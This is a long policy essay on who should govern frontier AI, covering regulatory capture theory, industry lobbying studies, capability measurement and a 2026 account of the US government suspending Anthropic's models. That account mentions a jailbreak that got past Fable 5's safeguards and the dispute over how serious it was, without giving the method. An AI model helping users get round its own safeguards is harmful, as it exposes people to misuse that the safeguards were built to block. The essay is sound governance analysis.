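# Who should govern frontier AI? Executives, legislatures, expert regulators, courts, companies and international bodies compared

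## What does it mean to govern frontier AI, and how can governors be compared?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model of this kind can write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so a model that qualifies this year may well not qualify next year.

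A handful of companies, the developers, train frontier AI models. In 2014, universities still released most machine-learning models, according to an essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. By 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Governing frontier AI therefore largely means setting, applying or enforcing rules for a few private firms. Six kinds of institution claim some part of that work and can act as governors: executives, legislatures, expert regulators (standing public bodies with specialist staff and statutory powers), courts, international bodies and the developers themselves.

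### Where a rule can take hold

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Because chips are physical, inspectors can count them and customs officers can stop them. The Just Security essay likens control of computing power to the licensing and inspection of laboratories that handle hazardous substances. It adds that the best-known use of such control so far, the United States' export controls on advanced chips for China, has a different aim.

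The next stage is training, a long computation that produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A governor can demand notice of a large training run, restrict the data or require security for the weights. The developer or an outsider then tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. At release, the developer either sells access to a model that stays on its own servers or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Most ordinary law applies at the next stage, when a bank, a hospital or a fraudster uses the model. The last point of control is withdrawal. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

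Proposals emphasize different stages of this chain. Narayanan and colleagues analyzed five American proposals. OpenAI's 2023 approach put the main decision at release, with the company's internal framework governing deployment rather than earlier choices about training. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which three civil-society groups published the same year, relied more on existing consumer and competition law, congressional bans on certain uses, and continued monitoring by independent auditors after release.

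A rule that applies only once a model is released does not cover the developer's own use of the model before then. Anthropic's researchers, for example, use the company's own models to help develop new ones, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which reported on a study of the company by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

Lawyers call a rule ex ante if it applies before harm occurs, as testing and licensing do, and ex post if it applies afterwards, as lawsuits and penalties do. Choosing between them has long been difficult in technology policy. The Just Security essay recounts David Collingridge's observation, made about half a century ago, that a technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify control, but slow and expensive to control by the time the harms are clear. He advised keeping decisions flexible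 or reversible. That advice works fairly well for frontier AI while a model stays on its developer's servers, but hardly at all once the weights are public.

### What each governor can do alone

An executive such as a president can issue orders to direct agencies, set conditions on government purchases and use powers granted by earlier statutes, including export controls. A later order can undo an earlier one, as happened in January 2025, when President Biden's successor revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.

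Legislatures make law that binds every developer within their jurisdiction, and they create and fund the bodies that enforce it, but they do not test models or fine companies themselves. In parliamentary systems such as the UK's, the executive normally commands a majority in the legislature, so it can turn its policies into statute more easily than the US president can.

An expert regulator can write detailed rules, license, inspect and penalise, within the limits of its statute. Few such regulators exist for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 public and other bodies with some role in governance, of which nine were dedicated AI regulators. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or a similar testing body, but the study found none assigned to monitor breaches of legal prohibitions. In those jurisdictions,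 separate bodies are responsible for testing models and penalising developers.

Courts can award damages, order a company to stop an activity, and set aside the act of a public body that exceeded its powers, but only after somebody brings a case. Developers can restrain themselves, and they can hold back a model faster than anyone else because they possess it, but they have no authority over competitors. International bodies let states agree on common standards or inspections, but mostly depend on those same states to carry them out. The Just Security essay argues that the structures of international organisations are ill-suited to the direct participation of private companies and often hostile to it.

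This report's list of six governors is a simplification. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, also counts the chip supply chain, universities, standard-setting organisations, the media and the public among the actors that shape AI, though much of their influence is exercised through one of the six. The six also depend on one another. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about legal instruments. A statute can create a duty but leave later rules to set out how it operates, and voluntary guidance can be more detailed than any statute but carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. The paper concludes that a country's AI policy is best judged as a portfolio. A country's AI governors are also best judged together.

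### Six yardsticks

Each of the following tests is a question that a reader can put to any of the six governors.

| Yardstick | Test |
|---|---|
| Speed | Can the governor put a binding decision into force before developers release their next generation of models? |
| Democratic legitimacy | Can voters remove the people who decide, or those who appointed them? |
| Technical competence | Can the governor's own staff check a developer's safety claim without taking the developer's word for it? |
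| Resistance to capture | Would the decision be the same if those who gain most from it had no money, access or favours to offer? |
| Openness to review | Can an outsider whom the decision affects obtain the reasons for it and ask a separate body to overturn it? |
| Reach across borders | Does the decision bind a developer whose offices and data centres are in another country? |

Capture usually means that public decisions are steadily skewed towards the interests of a regulated industry, but the test also covers officials who use their powers over companies for their own political benefit.

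### The pace that a governor has to match

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, ranks the tasks by how long people took, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (or, on a stricter version, 80% of the time). The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the horizon doubled about every four months in METR's original chart.

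In May 2026, METR itself warned on its time-horizon page that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". The update's new task set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, where models did worse. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

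Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart badly overstates what AI can do on real research tasks, and that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons and slower growth. OpenAI's figures do show that its agents' success varied widely by task. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but 25% of attempts to write code for running and serving models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But the figures also show fast change. The share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that the agents completed on their own rose from 13% in March to 35% in the autumn, though OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over.

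METR's study of Anthropic points to the same conclusion. According to Infobae, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

Legal procedures follow a different timescale. Their length varies too much for an average to mean much, but cases with known dates show the order of magnitude. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and a 2026 regulation revised the schedule for several of its duties on high-risk systems, as Prabhakar and colleagues set out. An American agency can make rules more quickly because it publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final text without a vote in Congress. The Federal Trade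 Commission proposed a ban on most non-compete clauses in January 2023 and adopted it in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won a ruling on liability in August 2024, with remedies and appeals still to come.

If task length doubles every four months, it will double nine times during a three-year procedure, growing by a factor of about 500. If the sceptics are right and the pace on messy work is half that, it will still grow by a factor of more than 20. Under either assumption, a rule that names particular abilities or tests will probably be out of date by the time it takes effect, so the dispute over METR's chart matters less for choosing a governor than for forecasting superintelligence.

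### Why no governor can do well on everything

Speed conflicts with review because review takes time. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which draws on interviews with members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, gives a small example: an executive order that tells agencies to list their own AI systems faces fewer legal and drafting tests than a statute that gives people a means of redress. Those tests are when people outside government can object, so a governor that skips them gains speed by removing that chance to object.

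Technical competence is hard to combine with resistance to capture. About 70% of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier, according to the Just Security essay. A regulator that wants staff who can read a training log will recruit many of them from developers, and some will hope to go back. Outside reviewers also depend on developers for information. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to unreleased results, but the company had the right to redact what was not public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the public still has to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Competent review can also be slow. This one took eleven weeks, more than half of a four-month doubling.

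Reach also trades off against legitimacy. An elected government's authority mostly stops at its border, and a body with authority over many countries answers to any one electorate only through several intermediaries.

### Comparing one imperfect institution with another

Every governor fails some test, so it is easy to argue against any of them. The economist Harold Demsetz described the mistake in such arguments in a 1969 paper, "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint". In what he called the nirvana approach, a critic compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one, finds a gap and concludes that the existing arrangement is inefficient. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reprints the passage. Demsetz wanted critics to compare real alternatives. They could still use an ideal as a standard, provided they applied it to all the alternatives.

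He named three fallacies that the nirvana approach is prone to, and each has a counterpart in arguments about AI. The grass-is-greener fallacy is the belief that an untried AI agency must do better than Congress, whose failures are already visible. The free-lunch fallacy is to ignore the money the agency would spend and the delays and errors it would cause. The people-could-be-different fallacy is the belief that the agency's staff will have none of the ambitions and loyalties that spoil the present arrangement.

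The legal scholar Neil Komesar turned the warning into a method in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). He argued that debates over law and policy dwell on which goals to pursue and neglect whether the market, the political process or the courts should pursue them. All three are large, complex and flawed. His earlier article, *In Search of a General Approach to Legal Analysis*, described the task as choosing the "best, or least imperfect, institution" for a given goal. A defect in one institution is therefore never enough to justify giving its work to another. For example, the slowness of Congress is not enough to justify having the president govern AI. That argument also depends on how an executive order would fare on review and legitimacy, and on whether a regulator or a court would do better than either Congress or the president.

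Komesar compares who has the means to take part in each process and who has enough at stake to do so. Shaffer (2013), in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, explains the two biases that result. A minoritarian bias lets a small, organised group get its way over a scattered majority. A majoritarian bias lets the majority ignore heavy burdens that fall on a few. These biases need different remedies, which is a good reason to keep the yardsticks separate. An elected legislature may pass the test of legitimacy and still show either bias. A court can protect the few, but it is expensive to use and so tends to favour those with money.

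Shaffer admires the method but lists its weaknesses. It compares broad types of institution and offers little on administrative agencies, a serious omission for AI, where an expert regulator is among the main candidates. It involves so many variables that a decision-maker in a hurry may struggle to use it. It also doesn't prevent its users from making the error Demsetz identified. Adrian Vermeule, another legal scholar, accepted that institutions must be compared, but still concluded that judges should always leave ambiguous statutes to agencies or legislatures. William Eskridge, who reviewed his work, complained of "agency nirvana".

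Shaffer argues that the method can also be too static, because giving authority to one institution prompts the others to respond. A court may strike down a rule, the agency rewrite it, and the legislature amend the statute, while companies that lost in one place try again in the next. A governor's score on any measure therefore depends partly on who still takes part in the later rounds, and a developer with permanent legal and lobbying staff can take part in all of them.

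## How does a governor come to serve the industry it governs?

Most people who would benefit from an AI rule do not know that anyone is drafting it, while the developers that would have to obey it employ staff to follow every draft. The theory of regulatory capture starts from this imbalance to explain how a public body can gradually come to favour the industry it oversees, often without bribes or dishonest officials.

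### Why five firms can outweigh 300 million people

The economist Mancur Olson set out the basic argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little, even if the large group has more at stake in total.

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $200 million and would be worth $5 to each of 300 million people. The rule would cost $1 billion in total and bring $1.5 billion in benefits, leaving the country $500 million better off. But if a developer can raise the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points by spending $10 million on lobbying, it saves $20 million on average, so it comes out ahead even if the other four do nothing. A citizen who spends an hour writing to her representative has probably given up more than $5 worth of time, and her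 letter will almost certainly not change the outcome.

If every citizen gave 20 cents, they would raise $60 million, more than the $50 million the five developers would spend at $10 million each. But each citizen would benefit from the rule whether or not she paid, so most would leave it to others. The developers are also tempted to let others pay, but five firms can easily see who has not contributed.

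The developers are therefore likely to win, though not certain to. A scandal can make millions of people care at once, and an advocacy group or an ambitious politician can organise on their behalf.

### What industries want from the state

The same imbalance can produce bad rules as well as block good ones. A rule that gave each developer $200 million and cost each citizen $5 might well pass even though the country would lose $500 million overall. This imbalance is central to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. According to ProMarket (2021), an online magazine published by a University of Chicago research centre, Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers. He concluded that industries usually obtain their own regulation, and that it mainly works to their advantage.

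In Stigler's theory, industries demand regulation and politicians supply it. An industry may want a subsidy, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer limits on new competitors to cash. For example, American quotas on imported oil cost the country at least $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much. But the refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm it attracted, whereas the quotas kept the gains among existing refiners.

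Stigler also pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. His statistical evidence came from the limits that states placed on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set stricter limits where railways carried freight over shorter distances, because trucks competed with them most there. States with worse roads also set stricter limits, but this need not reflect railway influence, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. Together with the number of trucks on farms, these factors explained about half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

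Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, but the article became the standard reference for the idea. It also claimed too much, and a later essay in ProMarket gives his sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example. Stigler accepted that some regulation plainly burdens its industry, but he treated such cases as exceptions.

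### How honest officials come to agree with an industry

Stigler's politicians know what they are selling. Later theories describe officials who sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

One explanation is that governors depend on the industry for information. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper, describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, who often work for the dominant technology companies. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, warns in a policy brief that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private companies pay more. An official can then reason carefully and still reach the industry's conclusion, because the industry chose which facts the official saw. Companies can withhold unfavourable results. They can also send so much material that nobody in the agency has time to check it, a tactic the legal scholar Wendy Wagner analysed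 as "information capture".

Another is cultural capture, an idea that James Kwak, also a legal scholar, developed in a chapter on the financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Even if no one offers them anything, officials who deal with an industry every week may come to share its assumptions and vocabulary until they cannot easily imagine another approach. They may see themselves as members of the same group, admire the industry's leaders, or know them socially.

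The revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry, can strengthen both effects. It also gives an official who hopes to work for a developer a reason not to offend it. But an official may also gain by making the rules demanding, because a company facing complicated rules will pay well for someone who wrote them.

Adding another body between government and industry does not remove these risks. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The companies would pay these regulators, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the regulators might help them cheat.

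### How to tell capture from influence

These mechanisms make capture plausible, but proving that it happened is much harder. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter call weak evidence a long-standing "open secret" in the field.

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had set up to oversee the railways. He wrote that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that with age it would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as their favourite proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter made a prediction.

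They propose a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose an agency drops the rule in the earlier example after the five developers lobby against it. The critic estimates that the rule would have brought the public a net gain of $500 million, but she still has to rule out other causes for the change, such as a budget cut, a court ruling or a new government. Now suppose the developers had shown the agency that the rule would be worth $2 to each person rather than $5. The benefits would then be $600 million against costs of $1 billion, and the agency would have served the public by dropping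 the rule. The lobbying and the result would be the same in both cases, so influence alone is not capture. An agency that refused to hear from industry would also make worse rules.

The public interest is the hardest part of the test to establish. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that critics might take it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for an old agency with a clear mandate, but it is less helpful where the legislature has not yet decided what it wants from AI regulation.

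Few cases meet every part of the test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's own example, is the closest American case, but even there they find the airlines' intent and effect hard to prove. They admit that so strict a test may miss some real capture, but they consider false accusations the more common error.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. If lobbying weakened the rule so that it cost each developer $100 million and gave each citizen $3, the country would still gain $400 million. They would call this weak capture if it met their test, and abolishing the rule would lose that gain. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency.

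Stigler mostly worried about industries that acquire rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened, removed or left unenforced. Deregulation is a poor cure for corrosive capture because it gives the industry what it wanted.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for the channels through which industry influences American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other policy experts. Most were in the United States. The researchers approached nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant to AI. These were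 the four that came up most:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, for instance by arguing that regulation would cost the United States a race with China. |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives make their case directly, at private meetings, dinners and panels. |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies' money and computing power steer what university researchers study. |
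| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold important facts or publicise favourable ones. One interviewee noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. |

Companies can set the agenda while appearing to help. Interviewees worried that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's 2023 commitments on when to strengthen its safeguards, would become the starting point for law. A former congressional staffer said that companies liked to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

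Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who took a stake in the AI company Mistral. According to Wei and colleagues, he had been a critic of the technology industry but then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. His case shows how valuable a former official can be as a lobbyist, but not that he favoured the industry while in office.

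Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy reflected capture at the time, and the paper also cautions against saying that it did. They were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of rules designed to keep out competitors. Interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and protecting privacy. Without some agreement on which goals come first, even the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to meet.

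*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research and exaggerating what a technology can do, and counts how often they appear in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had built up in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The study found 249 instances, many of which involved the framing of public debate, or companies ignoring or stretching existing law on matters such as copyright and privacy. The most common justification, in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

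The results depended heavily on how the articles were selected. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles, which came from a set the researchers had assembled because it dealt with capture, but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. The articles were also difficult to classify. Two researchers read each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could not agree on.

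Using some of the labels also means assuming what a critic would have to prove. For example, "playing victim" covers public complaints that rules are unfair, and its short definition applies whether or not the complaints are justified.

Interviews can reveal methods that leave no public record and show an investigator where to look. They cannot measure how strong a channel is, and the count of 15 for agenda-setting is a count of interviews, not changed policies. News coding can show which tactics and arguments reporters describe, but a successful private meeting may never reach the news. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not establish any effect on regulation, and their co-author Zeerak Talat also warned in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* (2026) against drawing a causal link. They nevertheless urge policymakers to treat capture as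 an emergency. Their data do not support that conclusion, but they give good reason to investigate.

A better investigation would follow one rule through all its drafts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a promising case. Birhane and colleagues say that industry took part in the drafting and that the code grew weaker at each stage, until protections for human rights became optional. Comparing the drafts could show how the policy changed. To show that companies caused the change, a researcher would also need their submissions and records of their meetings, and would have to check whether governments or independent experts had asked for the same edits.

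### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

According to Wei and colleagues, most people who say "regulatory capture" in debates about AI mean that established companies support strict rules, such as licensing, because newcomers cannot afford to follow them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, became an obvious target for this accusation in May 2023, when he asked the US Senate to license the most capable models. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these accusations, which also served the accusers' interests. Their examples include statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

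Many compliance costs are roughly the same for a large company and a small one. If testing, security and legal work cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that regulation burdens small firms more than large ones. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman notes that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far better than small ones, and that many smaller banks left the market under the costly rules of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. In an earlier study, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace-safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms, an effect they called predation.

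Carpenter and Moss object to the last step. A rule can hurt small firms because large firms designed it that way or because safety work has fixed costs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust standard once they had complied with it, and he presumed that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss argue that inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American law could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

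For frontier AI, only three of the interviewees discussed effects on competition. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought that developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not found commercial success, a reason that has weakened as their sales have grown. The former congressional staffer suggested a more modest version of the charge that seems plausible, in which a large company might want the law to copy its existing practices so that it would have little to change while its competitors had to catch up.

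Supporters of safety rules reply that thresholds can exempt small firms. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions are consistent with Stigler's finding that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

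Thresholds answer the objection for start-ups but less well for medium-sized challengers. A company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of that revenue on the same $20 million compliance bill, forty times the share that the $20 billion developer spends. Lawmakers could reduce this jump by phasing duties in. Companies can also lobby over the threshold itself. One of Wei's interviewees said that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that it covered fewer models. Another feared that industry would move duties from the companies that develop models to those that deploy them. That would burden many small businesses and spare the largest developers.

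The entrenchment argument is therefore a good reason to set thresholds carefully, but a weak reason to have no safety rules. The bigger danger for frontier AI is probably corrosive capture, in which an industry gets its regulation weakened. Carpenter and Moss point out that firms can easily unite behind lower costs for everyone, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

### When officials bend an industry

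People in office can also use regulatory power for their own benefit, by rewarding, punishing or steering companies. This is called political capture. An official might delay a developer's licence until its model stops giving unwelcome answers about the government, or drop an investigation after the company's owner endorses the president. Stigler allowed for this danger when he wrote that an industry may use the state for its own purposes or be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes".

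Carpenter and Moss's test also works here, with officeholders in place of the industry. A critic would have to show what the public interest required, how the decision departed from it, and that officials sought the departure for their own advantage. This is difficult to show for frontier AI because experts disagree about the risks, so an official can almost always offer a safety reason for helping or hurting a company. Even a campaign donation followed by a lenient decision is ambiguous, because the company may have bought the decision or the official may have demanded the money.

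Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. A central AI regulator would face pressure from these groups as well as from developers and officeholders. They might capture it to slow down a competitor, even if every developer opposed them.

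Protecting a regulator from one kind of capture can expose it more to another. If a president cannot dismiss a regulator at will, he has less power to make it punish his opponents. But voters then have less control over it too, and it still meets the industry every week. Tripartism, which gives public-interest groups a formal seat at those meetings, may offset the industry's advantage in access, but it does little to stop a president who can threaten to dismiss the regulator. The risk of political capture is greatest where one person controls licences, government contracts and prosecutions.

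## Can the executive act fast without acting arbitrarily?

In the United States that one person is the president, and the best argument for letting him govern frontier AI rests on the same concentration of power. The argument comes from Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788), which favored a single president over an executive council because one person would act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group.

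### What a president can do that other governors cannot

Secrecy matters because some facts about a model are dangerous to publish. If a model finds a flaw in banking software, officials can warn the banks without alerting criminals. A president can also call on the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and studies foreign hackers. Its staff can judge how much a new model would add to an enemy's abilities, and legislatures and courts have no comparable staff.

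Congress has also given presidents emergency powers. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block many kinds of dealings with foreigners. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their largest training runs. A president can also issue orders against other bodies that govern AI, as Trump did with EO 14365, which targets state AI laws.

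The executive can also act through procurement, which requires no emergency. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), when the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American business. Any customer may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the label also stopped defence contractors from using the models on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

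### From voluntary review to worldwide shutdown

Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. When the company introduced the first one in April 2026, it gave access to 12 American companies and then to about 40 more. The White House soon asked Anthropic not to expand access further, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, although officials had no specific power to stop the company. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

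On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had called off signing a similar draft on 21 May because he feared it would harm American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the draft allowed 90 days for reviewing a model and the final order cut this to 30 after industry leaders objected.

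The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

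On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and had reported it to Anthropic. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. The officials suggested that he tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials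 that evening or the next morning.

**On 12 June**, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both models. (The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* puts the 90 minutes after the formal order.) At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

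The ban allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it covered even foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

**14–18 June.** Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but the talks stalled by the 16th. White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

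On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 approved companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

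### Was the danger real?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that the administration acted reluctantly, after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. He also denied any link with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026). Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor for a different reason. Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organisations to the 111 they had approved for Mythos, and the administration suspected one of the new ones, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

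Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, Anthropic argued, no developer could release a new model. The company still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

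Amazon's report would settle much of this, but it is not public. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read it, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Her opinion carries considerable weight, though it was Anthropic that showed her the report.

The government's best argument is that, if Sacks was right, every extra day gave attackers more time with the model, whereas a mistaken shutdown would deprive customers of it for a few weeks. That argument supports a short suspension while somebody checks the facts. But Lutnick's order had no end date and set no test that Anthropic could pass to have it lifted.

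It is also unclear how well officials checked the facts beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not formally reviewed it and did not need to. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. If the evaluation began with Jassy's call, officials would have had about a day to complete it.

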